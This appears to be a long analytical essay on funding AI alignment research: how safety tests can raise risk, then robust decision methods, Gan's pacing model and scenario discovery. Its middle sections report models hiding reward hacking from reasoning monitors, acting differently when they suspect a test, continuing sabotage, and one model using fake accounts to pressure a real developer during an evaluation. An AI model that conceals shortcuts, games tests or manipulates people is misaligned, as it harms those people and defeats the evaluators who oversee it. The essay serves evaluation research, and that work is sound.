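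The rule also leaves out what developers learn when a model fails a test. A failure can reveal a flaw in the training method, and fixing the flaw makes the next model less likely to be dangerous. If failures on the poor test help developers bring *q* down from 10 to 7 percent, the risk with the test is 4.9 percent, slightly lower than with no test. But developers can also respond to a failure by training the model until it passes. If that removes only the behavior the test detects, *q* stays the same and *m* goes up.

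Another simplification is counting all dangerous models equally. A test that catches clumsy misbehavior but misses subtle misbehavior could have a low *m* and still pass the models that would do the most damage. The rule also leaves out safe models that fail the test. Holding those back costs the company money, which gives it a reason to loosen the test.

Nobody can observe *m* directly, because that would require knowing which of the models that passed are dangerous. Researchers can build models with known faults and count how many a test catches, but planted faults may be easier to find than those that arise in ordinary training. The evidence from 2026 is indirect. It shows that several signals safety testers depend on have become less reliable.

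### A penalty that made shortcuts harder to see

Most advanced models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check this text for signs of misbehavior, usually with another model's help. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that made this check less reliable. Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts, a form of reward hacking, to the model's written reasoning.

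According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted on LessWrong in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), solutions with features typical of reward hacking became 26 percent more common over the course of training, while words about hacking became 61 percent less common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start of training to 36.4 percent by the end.

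A safety team that only counted mentions would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half, when it had apparently risen by a quarter. The silent share more than tripled as mentions fell. For a monitor that relies entirely on written reasoning, that share is roughly equivalent to *m*, but for single shortcuts instead of whole models.

In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer see the reasoning, Google found that mentions of hacking stayed roughly level, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. The run was small and not part of any released Google model, and the features typical of hacking are only an indirect measure of it. But the result fits earlier work. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites research from 2025 in which training a model against a monitor of its reasoning encouraged concealment. Google gives the episode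 as a reason for not penalizing what its models write in their reasoning. A funder might apply the same lesson to any project that promises cleaner-looking reasoning, because the project could score well by destroying the evidence that testers need.

Sometimes the right test doesn't exist yet. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older Google model, has more control over what it writes in its reasoning than any current model. That makes its reasoning weaker evidence of what it is doing. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because researchers had not yet created the benchmark that measures this control.

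### Models that suspect a test

Testers assume that a model will behave in use as it does in the test. This assumption may not hold if the model can tell when it is being tested, an ability that researchers call evaluation awareness. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

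A model's suspicion that it is being tested does not bias the test if the model behaves the same way regardless, as Anthropic asks its models to do. The suspicion matters when it changes what the model does. Anthropic has tried to measure how often this happens with Mythos 5.2 by having an investigator examine the model's internal activity during each audit conversation. A judge then scores the conversation from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43 percent of conversations, compared with 36, 35 and 32 percent for three earlier models.

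The same post criticizes Anthropic for saying almost nothing about whether these choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell how much less to trust the safety results. One experiment that Großmann cites points to inflated scores. After extra training on texts describing evaluation procedures, models refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks.

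But evaluation awareness can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, during a UK AISI test of hacking ability, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people who had nothing to do with the test. It used fake accounts to press a software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues re-created the situation in simulations to find out why (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar but less marked behaviour.

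Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behavior as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model thought the setting was simulated. Otherwise a developer could dismiss nearly every bad result, since models now often suspect they are being tested. Good behavior by a model that suspects a test deserves less weight, because the suspicion may have caused the good behavior.

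Newer models did better than Mythos 5 on this kind of test, and XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about why. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have recognized more often that they were being tested. In the rule, better training would mean a lower *q* and more frequent recognition would mean a higher *m*, but the test scores would look the same in both cases.

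Results can also depend on how testers set up a situation. UK AISI found no case of a model sabotaging research unprompted. It also ran tests that began with sabotage already under way. Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage 7 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for Sonnet 4.6, 3 percent for Opus 4.6 and zero for Opus 4.7. The first set of tests alone would have made all four models look equally safe. The institute cautions that its methods are still in development and that evaluation awareness is increasing.

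### What outside reviewers could confirm

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models were very unlikely to have a severe hidden misalignment, meaning harmful goals that its staff had missed and that would affect the model's behavior everywhere. The report gives four lines of evidence, including experience with earlier models and the results of Anthropic's own alignment tests. Based on each line alone, Anthropic rates such misalignment as only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but based on all four together, it rates it as "very unlikely". Combining them this way is reasonable if they could fail for different reasons. However, if models have been recognizing tests for some time, that could undermine both the test results and the experience with earlier models. The report lists underestimated evaluation awareness among its limitations.

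Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

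The reason for a low risk rating matters to anyone planning ahead, because good alignment training might carry over to the next model but limited capability will not last. A government that read only "low risk" could easily assume that the safeguards were working and that the next report would probably reach the same conclusion.

Jurkovic and colleagues also read examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is the clearest sign in the 2026 evidence that a published safety document could leave outsiders too confident. However, the review was "relatively lightweight" and relied entirely on what Anthropic had written. Anthropic could have blocked the review or cut parts of it, but removed nothing.

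METR had much better access for a second investigation, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold that Anthropic had set.

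This time the public could see less of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The stated aim was to prevent capability spillover, but the cuts also kept outsiders from checking the conclusions. Funders of safety evaluations face the same conflict whenever a useful result could also help developers build more capable AI.

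All this suggests that *m* is higher than developers would like and may be rising. But nobody has shown that a company released a dangerous model because it passed a test and would otherwise have held it back, so this evidence does not show that any test has made the world more dangerous. There is little evidence about *d*. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both said they had slowed part of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents in 2026. So companies sometimes hold back when they are worried, and a misleading test could remove that worry.

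### Norms of evidence for safety claims

It is much harder to show that a model will never do something than to show that it can, which takes only one success. Suppose a model behaves well in *n* tests drawn at random from the situations it will meet in use. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of passing all *n* tests would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*. A thousand clean tests are therefore consistent with a failure rate of 0.3 percent, or 3,000 failures in a million tasks. Ruling out more than one failure in a million tasks by the same standard takes about three million clean tests. Even then, the result holds only if the tests resemble real use and the model cannot recognize them.

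Großmann cites a mathematical proof from 2026 that no finite number of observations can, in general, certify alignment across an unlimited range of situations. Such proofs concern the worst case, and a narrow system with a clear specification may be much easier to check. For the general-purpose models that companies now sell, evidence can support a safety claim more or less well but cannot prove it.

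Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a code of eight principles for how researchers should support such claims. Its basic idea is that the worse and less reversible a possible failure is, the stronger the evidence has to be. Aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Navaie accepts that alignment researchers can't calculate a comparable number, because they have no long record of accidents and no complete list of the ways a model could fail.

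| Principle | What it would require |
|---|---|
| Radical transparency | Register hypotheses in advance and release code, data and tests, with documented exceptions for dangerous information |
| Comprehensive integrity | Report failed and null results, and disclose funding and conflicts of interest |
| Evidence-proportional claims | Make each claim only as strong as the measured support for it |
| Adversarial verification | Pay at least one independent team to try to break any major safety claim |
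| Stewardship of research materials | Maintain data, benchmarks and models so that others can check them |
| Institutionalized skepticism | Publish critics' reports beside the paper and reward people who find flaws |
| Uncertainty accounting | Keep an up-to-date register of what is unknown, with numbers |
| Epistemic hygiene | Label speculation and appoint devil's advocates |

Navaie then checked ten alignment papers for five signs of good practice. Nine discussed their limitations substantially. The four papers on robustness or on attacking models to find flaws reported worst-case or adversarial results, but none of the six on RLHF or the inner workings of models did. Only one paper met the standard for transparency, and only one for complete reporting. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim.

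Ten papers is a tiny sample, and Navaie did all the scoring alone. Finding no independent checks in ten papers is compatible with a true rate as high as 27.8 percent. Even at that rate, most alignment results would reach funders and companies untested by anyone outside the original team. A larger study, with at least 30 papers and a second scorer, is under way.

Under the code, independent teams would try to break results, which takes money, computing power and often access to a company's models. A funder could set aside part of each large grant for this work, or support teams that do nothing else. The transparency rule also conflicts with preventing spillover, as Anthropic's redactions show. Navaie deals with this through graded levels of disclosure. Researchers who withhold something have to list what it is, explain why, give reviewers some way to see it and say when they will reconsider.

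Cotra, who works at METR, doubts that the field is ready to verify safety claims. Companies' statements about the risk of losing control of AI are too general to confirm or refute, and good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training has taught a model to do well on them. Ren and colleagues found that ordinary capability gains raise some safety scores, which is another reason for doubt. Cotra would rather have outside investigators produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Readers could then judge for themselves and tell which investigators were competent and which were too friendly to the companies that gave them access.

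The two proposals are mostly compatible. Navaie's rules work best for a research paper with a definite claim, and Cotra's approach suits questions that nobody has yet made precise enough to test. Either could also create false confidence if companies treated compliance as proof of safety. Navaie says that following the rules does not certify any system as safe, and adds safeguards against people who meet their wording but not their purpose in order to look good. Nobody yet knows whether following the rules makes safety claims more accurate.

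### Levees and building on flood plains

Flood planners have long worried about a similar problem, which they now call the levee effect. A levee is an embankment that keeps a river off the land beside it. It stops the frequent small floods, so the land seems safe and people build on it. When a flood comes over the top or breaks through, it destroys much more than it would have before the levee was built. In the 1940s the American geographer Gilbert White criticized relying on levees and similar structures alone.

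Official rules can strengthen false confidence. In the United States, homeowners with federally backed mortgages usually have to buy flood insurance if they live in a mapped high-risk zone. Homeowners behind a levee that meets the federal standard generally don't have to, even though a flood bigger than the standard covers would still reach them.

Suppose 100 houses stand on a flood plain that floods once every 50 years on average, and each flood destroys every house. The average loss is two houses a year. A levee cuts the frequency of floods to once every 200 years. If nobody builds anything new, the average loss falls to half a house a year, but if the number of houses grows to 500, it rises to two and a half. The levee reduces the average loss only if there are fewer than 400 houses.

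More building behind a levee does not prove that the levee caused it, because governments tend to put levees where people already live or where they expect a town to grow. The effect is also unlikely where the land is already full or planning rules prevent building. Some of the building is sensible, since the land is safer and people have good reasons to live there. The levee effect is therefore a possibility to check in each place, and alignment funders should likewise check whether the comparison holds in each case.

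The comparison does show that a safety test can change how widely people use a model, which the test-and-release rule leaves out. After a model passes, its developer might let it work unsupervised or give it access to more computers. If a dangerous model does *k* times as much harm after passing a test as it would have without one, the test helps only if *km* is less than *d*. In the earlier invented example, even the good test, which passes only 20 percent of dangerous models, does more harm than good once *k* exceeds 2.5.

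This can happen without any public release. Anthropic considers catastrophic harm less likely to come from customers' use of its models than from use of the models inside the company. A test's effect on risk therefore also depends on what a model is allowed to do within the company after passing it.

### When the company would release the model anyway

The best reply to these worries is that companies will release powerful models whether or not good tests exist. If a company would release every dangerous model, *d* is 100 percent, and any test that stops some of them helps. The poor test that raised the risk from 5 to 7 percent at a cautious company lowers it from 10 to 7 percent at a reckless one. Navaie argues similarly that clinical trials can't cover every patient or remove all risk, but standards for trials have still made claims about treatments more reliable.

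The reply holds only if the reckless company keeps back the models that fail, which is doubtful for a company that would otherwise release everything. If it releases half of the dangerous models that fail, the poor test lowers the risk only from 10 to 8.5 percent. If the company also gives models wider access because they passed, even that gain could disappear. Before paying for a test, a funder therefore needs to find out what the companies that will use it already do when a model worries them, and what they have committed to do when one fails.

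## Modelling a research portfolio across many futures

Both kinds of harm depend on numbers that nobody can observe. Whether a project's spillover outweighs its benefit depends on how much sooner its results bring powerful AI, and whether a safety test helps depends on how cautious companies would be without it. A funder can still calculate what a portfolio would do at many possible values of these numbers, and Robust Decision Making is a procedure for doing this.

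Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, divide the procedure into four steps. The people with a stake in the decision first agree on their goals, their options and what they don't know. Analysts then run a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, and each run gives the result of one plan in one future. Next, they search the runs for the conditions under which the plan fails. If the search suggests a better plan, they test that one too. Finally, the planners compare the remaining plans and decide whether extra protection is worth its price.

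### Setting up the problem

Agreeing on the problem means writing four lists, which analysts often label X, L, R and M. X stands for the unknowns outside the planner's control, L for the levers, or actions the planner can take, R for the relationships that determine how both affect the results, and M for the measures of success.

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in Southern California, went through this with RAND in 2007. Two years earlier it had written a long-range plan that ignored climate change. Its six unknowns included the future climate, the price of imported water and the agency's own success at recycling. Its levers included storing surplus water and helping customers use less. A simulation of the region's water supply up to 2030 linked the two. The measure was total cost, including the cost of shortages, and the agency counted the plan as failing if this was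 at least 20 percent above its best estimate. The plan failed in 120 of 200 futures, which does not mean a 60 percent chance of failure, because nobody had said how likely each future was. The agency eventually chose a version that failed in 25.

Lempert and colleagues describe the model's role as "mapping assumptions to consequences", which is more modest than forecasting. The model can therefore be useful even if no single run resembles what eventually happens, but the mapping has to be roughly right. A water agency can get most of its mapping from hydrology and accounting, whereas alignment researchers disagree about the mapping as well as the assumptions.

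Climate economists have a similar problem, since their models differ in structure as well as in parameter values. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) tests policies across different model structures without assigning a probability to any of them. It contrasts this with an earlier study that tried three values for each of two parameters in one climate-economy model. An alignment funder could likewise run one model in which months of safety progress add up, and another in which, as Soares argues, one slow chain of theoretical work delays everything else.

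### The unknowns in alignment funding

An alignment funder can choose how much of the budget to give each line of work, how much to leave unspent, and what conditions to attach to grants, such as delaying publication of a result that could speed up AI. The natural measure of success is the change in the probability of catastrophe, with no increase as the minimum standard. Reporting the effect on the speed of AI progress separately also helps, because Tallinn and the Schmidts could then accept the same calculation and still choose different portfolios if they disagree about how fast AI should progress.

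A portfolio's rating can depend on whether it is compared with the best available choice or judged by the risk that remains. In Gan's study of how one company should divide its computing power, the recommended division did nearly as well as a fully informed choice in every version of the model without spillover. Yet in one of those versions, where the danger continues after AI surpasses top experts, it left a 99.25 percent chance of catastrophe, and the other permitted divisions were about as bad.

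In *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety*, a talk about what portfolio of safety work we should want, Cotton-Barratt sorts the unknowns into timelines, the setting in which developers build advanced AI, the technology they use, and the safety work itself. The table below draws on that list, adds the unknowns behind the two kinds of harm, and suggests who could set a range for each.

| Unknown | What it affects | Who could set the range |
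|---|---|---|
| When powerful AI arrives | Whether slow theoretical work finishes in time | Forecasters who disagree with one another |
| Which technology it uses | Whether methods built for today's models still work | Researchers who favor different approaches |
| How many groups build it, and how openly | How fast a new method spreads | Company staff and people who study the industry |
| How far a result speeds up AI | The harm from training methods | Engineers at rival companies, who know what they would have built anyway |
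| How often tests pass dangerous models | The value of tests | Outside evaluators who plant faults in models |
| What companies do without a test | The value of tests | Former staff, and records of past releases |
| What other funders will pay for | The value of the next grant in each area | The other funders |

A range should be wide enough to include the view of everyone in the dispute. For example, guesses about how much sooner powerful AI would arrive because of ChatGPT's release ran from one to 16 weeks, so a fair range would cover all of them. The team behind a project usually knows most about its possible spillover but gains from a low estimate, so a funder could take the low end of the range from the team and the high end from a critic.

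Estimates of how much safety research advances capabilities sometimes rest on little more than an assumption. In *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals, the forecasting group AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capabilities. To estimate the effect of one proposal, the group assumed that safety research using 25 percent of a company's computing power would advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent spent on capability research. That makes spillover one-fifth of the safety effort, but the group doesn't say where the figure comes from.

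Ten unknowns with five possible values each give nearly 10 million futures, so analysts run only a sample of them. They can also drop some unknowns, but according to Cotton-Barratt, an unknown that the funder isn't trying to change still matters if a different value would make the funder prefer different work. Sarma and colleagues advise funders to pay for research that reduces the uncertainties their decisions depend on.

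Cotton-Barratt also offers a formula for choosing between work aimed at two different futures. It multiplies the relative odds of the futures by the relative leverage, meaning how much more difference the work makes in one than in the other. Suppose money makes six times as much difference if powerful AI is 5 years away as it does if AI is 50 years away. If the 5-year future is a quarter as likely as the 50-year one, work aimed at it is worth 1.5 times as much. A funder who doesn't trust the odds can use the formula to find how likely the 5-year future must be for work aimed at it to be the better choice. In this example, it must be more than one-sixth as likely as the 50-year future, and people may find it easier to agree on whether it passes that threshold than on an exact probability.

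### An invented example

The following example and all its numbers are invented. A funder can pay for theory, training methods or tests. Each value is how much the risk of catastrophe falls, in hundredths of a percentage point, if the funder spends the whole budget on one line of work. A value of 6 would lower a 10 percent risk to 9.94 percent, and a negative value means the risk rises.

- Theory is worth 1 in every future.
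- Training methods are worth 6 − 10*u*, where *u* runs from 0 to 1 and stands for the harm from faster capabilities.
- Tests are worth 4 − 8*w*, where *w* runs from 0 to 1 and stands for how far the tests mislead.

Setting each unknown to its lowest or highest value gives four corner futures.

| Line of work (invented values) | *u* = 0, *w* = 0 | *u* = 1, *w* = 0 | *u* = 0, *w* = 1 | *u* = 1, *w* = 1 |
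|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Training methods | 6 | −4 | 6 | −4 |
| Tests | 4 | 4 | −4 | −4 |

If the funder splits the budget, with shares *a* for theory, *b* for training methods and *c* for tests, the simplest model adds up the parts:

result = *a* + *b*(6 − 10*u*) + *c*(4 − 8*w*)

Unspent money adds nothing to the result. An equal three-way split gives about 3.7, 0.3, 1 and −2.3 in the four corners, so its result stays positive if either unknown turns out badly, but not if both do. The formula is linear, so every portfolio's best and worst results fall at the corners. The futures in between show where a result changes sign.

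When *u* and *w* are both 0.5, the middle of their ranges, theory and training methods are each worth 1, so a funder who planned from those values alone would rate them equally. Across the full ranges, theory is always worth 1, while the value of training methods varies from −4 to 6.

### What the simple sum leaves out

In this sum, the last dollar in each line of work counts as much as the first. That is rarely true of research, because a funder usually pays for the best projects first. Suppose instead that the benefit of training methods grows with the square root of the money spent, while the harm still grows in proportion to it. In the worst future for training methods, putting the whole budget into them still adds 4 to the risk. But a tenth of the budget now brings a benefit of about 1.9 and a harm of 1, so it lowers the risk by 0.9. In that future, any share below 36 percent lowers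 the risk and any share above it raises the risk.

The reverse is also possible. If one published result is enough to give other companies the idea, most of the harm comes with the first grant, and later money adds mainly benefit. A funder should then either stay out or commit enough for the benefit to outweigh the harm.

The sum also leaves out the ways one project can offset another's harm. Suppose *w* is 0.75, so that a full budget for tests would add 2 to the risk. A team then finds a way to stop models from recognizing tests, which lowers *w* to 0.25. The same spending on tests would now reduce the risk by 2. The sum leaves out this benefit because it treats *w* as fixed. To include it, the planner would make *w* depend on how much money goes to checking the tests.

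Projects can also make one another worse, or fail for the same reason. A funder might diversify by splitting the budget evenly between training methods and tests, which in the example does harm only when both *u* and *w* are high. Suppose *u* and *w* each have a 30 percent chance of being 1 and are otherwise 0. The split then does harm 9 percent of the time if *u* and *w* are independent, but 30 percent of the time if a single cause determines both. The average result is 2.3 in both cases, so a funder who looked only at averages would miss the difference.

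A shared cause is quite plausible, since both lines of work may depend on findings from today's models carrying over to later ones. Faster capabilities progress could also make tests less reliable, because more capable models may be better at recognizing when they are being tested. A planner can include this in the model by making *w* rise with *u*, or by adding an unknown that affects both.

A funder who wants to do no harm even in the worst case needs to spend at least four dollars on theory for every dollar spent on the other two lines of work combined. This works only because the example assumes theory is perfectly safe. Real theoretical work might finish too late to be useful, or might speed up AI more than anyone expected. If the example treated theory's effect as uncertain too, the only safe choice would be to leave the money unspent.

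### Gan's model of pacing AI

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, builds a much fuller model around one unknown, the productivity of safety research. In Gan's model, a regulator wants to make two promises about a leading AI company. The first is that the monthly risk of humans permanently losing control of AI will stay below a ceiling. The second is that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late, because a longer delay could let a rival overtake the company. The regulator has to set the rules before learning how productive safety research is.

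The company's computing power doubles every six months. It normally gives 50 percent to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. Capability rises from 0, where AI fully automates software engineering, to 1, where it outperforms top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. At full speed this takes 18 months. Safety research meanwhile builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, which makes every later model less dangerous:

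monthly danger = (*h* + *kv*) × e^(−*S*)

Here *h* is the danger of running a model at the current capability level, *k* is the danger of each step up, and *v* is the speed of progress. Adding about 0.7 to *S* halves the danger.

Without any safety research, the final model's danger would be about 57 times the ceiling, so the company needs enough knowledge to halve the danger 5.8 times. If the company spends all its computing power on safety and research is as productive as Gan's baseline, each halving takes 2.9 months and the total is 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months (the normal 18 plus 12). If safety research could be less than 0.57 times (17.2/30) as productive as the baseline, no rule can guarantee both promises.

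Passing this bound is not enough, because the calculation leaves no computing power for building the models. Gan therefore tests a specific plan. The company spends 12 months on safety research alone and then follows its original development path a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so repeating the path takes 12.5 percent of it instead of 50 percent, and the rest goes to safety research. With this plan, the company can keep both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the baseline. Between 0.57 and 0.69, nobody knows whether any plan would work.

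At a productivity of 0.69, the plan leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed. This comparison slightly understates the plan's effect, because the 75 percent figure is for baseline productivity and full speed would be more dangerous with less productive research. At half the baseline productivity, the chance of catastrophe at full speed would be 93.5 percent.

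The plan forgoes 13 percent of the value that customers would have received over five years. They get nothing for the first 30 months, and the five-year loss looks small only because later services are far more valuable than early ones in the model. A regulator with enough evidence to rule out any productivity below the baseline could use a plan that forgoes only 4.1 percent and also leaves a risk of 8 percent. Gan concludes that measuring how much safety research reduces danger would help keep both promises without giving up too much value, and a research funder could pay for that work.

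Gan also compares several rules across ten versions of how safety research might work, an exercise similar to Robust Decision Making. Compute floors guarantee minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research. A safety pause temporarily stops capability research and moves its computing power to safety. A ceiling slows the company just enough to keep the monthly danger below a limit. Gan adjusts each rule to cause a delay of at most 12 months, and sets the risk at full speed to 75 percent in every version. The table gives the fall in the probability of catastrophe, in percentage points, for five of the ten versions.

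| Version | Compute floors | Safety pause | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 58.6 | 54.8 | 10.5 |
| Safety research is a quarter as productive | 15.3 | 20.8 | −24.5 |
| Half of safety knowledge carries over to the strongest models | 47.2 | 41.9 | −1.9 |
| Safety research benefits from growing computing power | 70.9 | 67.8 | 73.7 |
| A fifth of safety computing also advances capability | 58.6 | 48.7 | −23.9 |

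The ceiling is the best of the three rules in one of these versions and raises the risk in three. When safety research is weak, the company has to slow down so much to stay under the ceiling that a smaller monthly risk adds up over many more months. Floors and safety pauses lower the risk in all ten versions. A funder who doubts any single forecast would look for research projects that also lower the risk in every version, but Gan's model doesn't distinguish between projects.

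### Which of Gan's inputs are judgments

Gan says the numbers are not estimates. Four of them come from the AI Futures Project: the 18 months, the 75 percent risk, the roughly one year that a rival would need to catch up if the leader stopped, and the number of leading companies. The project wrote that it was "highly uncertain about takeoff speed and alignment difficulty" and gave its main figures "for the sake of example". Gan also cites lower figures for the risk, including a forecasting group's 25 percent by 2100 and medians of 5 to 10 percent in surveys of AI researchers. Gan chose other inputs for illustration, including how the company divides its computing power and how much AI speeds up its own development.

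The baseline productivity is also a judgment rather than a measurement. The AI Futures Project guessed that strict safety regulation would cut the risk from 75 to about 40 percent. Gan represents that regulation as a 12-month pause at the start and calculates that, for the pause to have this effect, a month of safety research at the normal level must remove 8.3 percent of all later danger. The bound of 0.57 is therefore a fraction of a number that Gan derived from a guess, and a regulator can't use it until somebody measures real safety research on the same scale.

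Gan reran the model with full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent, and the bounds stayed at 0.57 and 0.69. This offers limited reassurance because Gan lowered the ceiling along with the risk, so the final AI model was still 57 times too dangerous. Other changes affect the results more. If the climb to top-expert AI takes 36 months instead of 18, the bounds fall to 0.50 and 0.59, but the cost to customers rises from 13 to 43 percent. If only half of safety knowledge carries over to the strongest models, the plan requires research to be slightly more productive than the baseline.

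### Whether guessed inputs inform or mislead

A funder who refuses to model these quantities still has to guess them, and the guess is harder to see. RAND's study of terrorism insurance shows how much a hidden guess can matter. In 2007 the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for insurers. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that renewal would cost taxpayers money. They had assumed that, without the guarantee, a future Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND couldn't predict what Congress would do, so it tried every level of compensation from 0 to 100 percent, in thousands of runs that varied 17 unknowns. According to Lempert and colleagues, the two agencies would have reached the opposite conclusion if they had assumed almost any other level of compensation.

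The insurance study had two advantages over any model of alignment funding. Compensation had to fall between 0 and 100 percent of losses, so the guessed range covered nearly everything that could happen. RAND also had a risk-modeling company's estimates of how likely attacks were. The harm from faster capabilities has no comparable limit. In the invented example, where the largest possible harm is 10, training methods do harm in 40 percent of the range of *u*. If the maximum were 5, they would never do harm and would match or beat theory in every future. If it were 20, they would do harm in 70 percent of the range. The result depends largely on the chosen maximum, so the share of futures in which a portfolio fails is not very informative by itself.

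Break-even points are more robust because they don't depend on the range. In the example, training methods beat theory as long as the harm from faster capabilities is less than 5. That figure still depends on the invented benefits of 6 and 1, but people who disagree about the harm can use it to focus on whether the harm is less than 5.

A model can also show which unknown is worth measuring. Gan's study of computing power compares two places a company could get extra computing power for safety: its customers and its capability research. In the main case, taking it from capability research becomes the better choice once research uses more than 64 percent of the company's computing power. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 62 percent of its spending on computing went to something other than paying customers in 2025, and at least 73 percent in the first half of 2026. This figure, which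 an accountant can check, therefore rose past 64 percent. It also includes free users and internal use, so the true research share could still be below 64 percent, but better records would show whether it is.

The greater danger is that a funder forgets where the numbers came from. Like a safety test, a portfolio model can become a substitute for caution. A grantmaker who would have hesitated over a training project may approve it after reading that the portfolio does no harm in 95 percent of futures, even though an analyst invented those futures. It would help to commit to the model's input ranges before anyone sees the results, and to let the project's strongest critic choose the pessimistic end of each range.

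## Scenario discovery: finding the conditions in which a portfolio does harm

Testing a portfolio in thousands of futures produces more results than a funder can read. Scenario discovery searches those results for the few conditions under which the portfolio fails. A funder might learn, for example, that a portfolio does harm mainly when research greatly speeds up AI and safety tests also give misleading results.

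RAND analysts used it on a transport plan for the Sacramento region, which aimed to meet targets for mobility, fairness and greenhouse gas emissions by 2035. *Decision Support for Wicked Problems* (Lempert, 2021) reports that three things mostly determined whether the plan would succeed: the fuel efficiency of cars, how strongly people's driving responds to its cost, and how strongly it responds to economic growth. The planners could then concentrate on these three and worry less about the other factors in the analysis.

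### From thousands of runs to one box

After running the model in every sampled future, the analyst marks the futures in which the plan misses its minimum standard. For an alignment funder, these are the futures in which the portfolio does more harm than good.

Next, an algorithm searches for a region where the marked futures cluster. The usual choice is the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999. PRIM starts with a box that contains every future. It tries removing a thin slice, often 5 percent of the futures in the box, from either end of each unknown's range. It keeps the cut that leaves the box with the highest share of failures, then repeats the process on the smaller box. The method is "patient" because each slice is thin, so a single poor cut does little damage. At the end, it tries adding slices back in case it cut too far.

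The result is a short list of limits, such as "spillover above this level and test errors above that one". The list omits any unknown that PRIM never cuts. If a model has ten unknowns and the box limits only two, the funder has good reason to study those two first.

A good box has high coverage, the share of all failures that lie inside it, and high density, the share of futures inside it that are failures. Both matter, because a box around every future has perfect coverage but is useless to the funder, and a tiny box around a single failure has perfect density but leaves out nearly all the other failures. Lempert adds a third test, whether people can understand the result. The example in the talk is a box with 75 percent density and 82 percent coverage, defined by only two conditions.

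Density usually rises and coverage falls as PRIM peels, so the algorithm can't pick the best box by itself. It reports many boxes, and planners choose one that suits their decision, as Lempert (2017) explains in *Scenarios Emergent!*. The talk also mentions an experiment in which people who saw scenarios chose robust plans more often than people who saw forecasts.

### Two boxes for the invented example

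In the invented example, the funder now splits the budget equally between training methods and tests and spends nothing on theory. The portfolio's result is

5 − 5*u* − 4*w*

where *u* is the harm from faster capabilities and *w* is how far the tests mislead, each from 0 to 1. The portfolio raises the risk whenever 5*u* + 4*w* is more than 5. If the analyst spreads 1,000 futures evenly over both ranges, about 400 of them fail.

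Suppose each cut removes a tenth of the futures in the box. Cutting the lowest values of *u* loses no failures, because the portfolio never does harm when *u* is below 0.2, and it raises the density from 40 to 44.4 percent. Cutting the lowest values of *w* loses four failures and raises the density to only 44 percent. PRIM therefore cuts *u*, then cuts it twice more before first cutting *w*.

The exact limits depend on how thin the slices are. The table compares two boxes with round limits, which are easier to remember and use.

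| Box (invented example) | Futures inside | Failures inside | Density | Coverage | Share of futures outside that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 1,000 | 400 | 40% | 100% | – |
| *u* > 0.3 and *w* > 0.3 | 490 | 358 | 73% | 89% | 8% |
| *u* > 0.5 and *w* > 0.5 | 250 | 244 | 97.5% | 61% | 21% |

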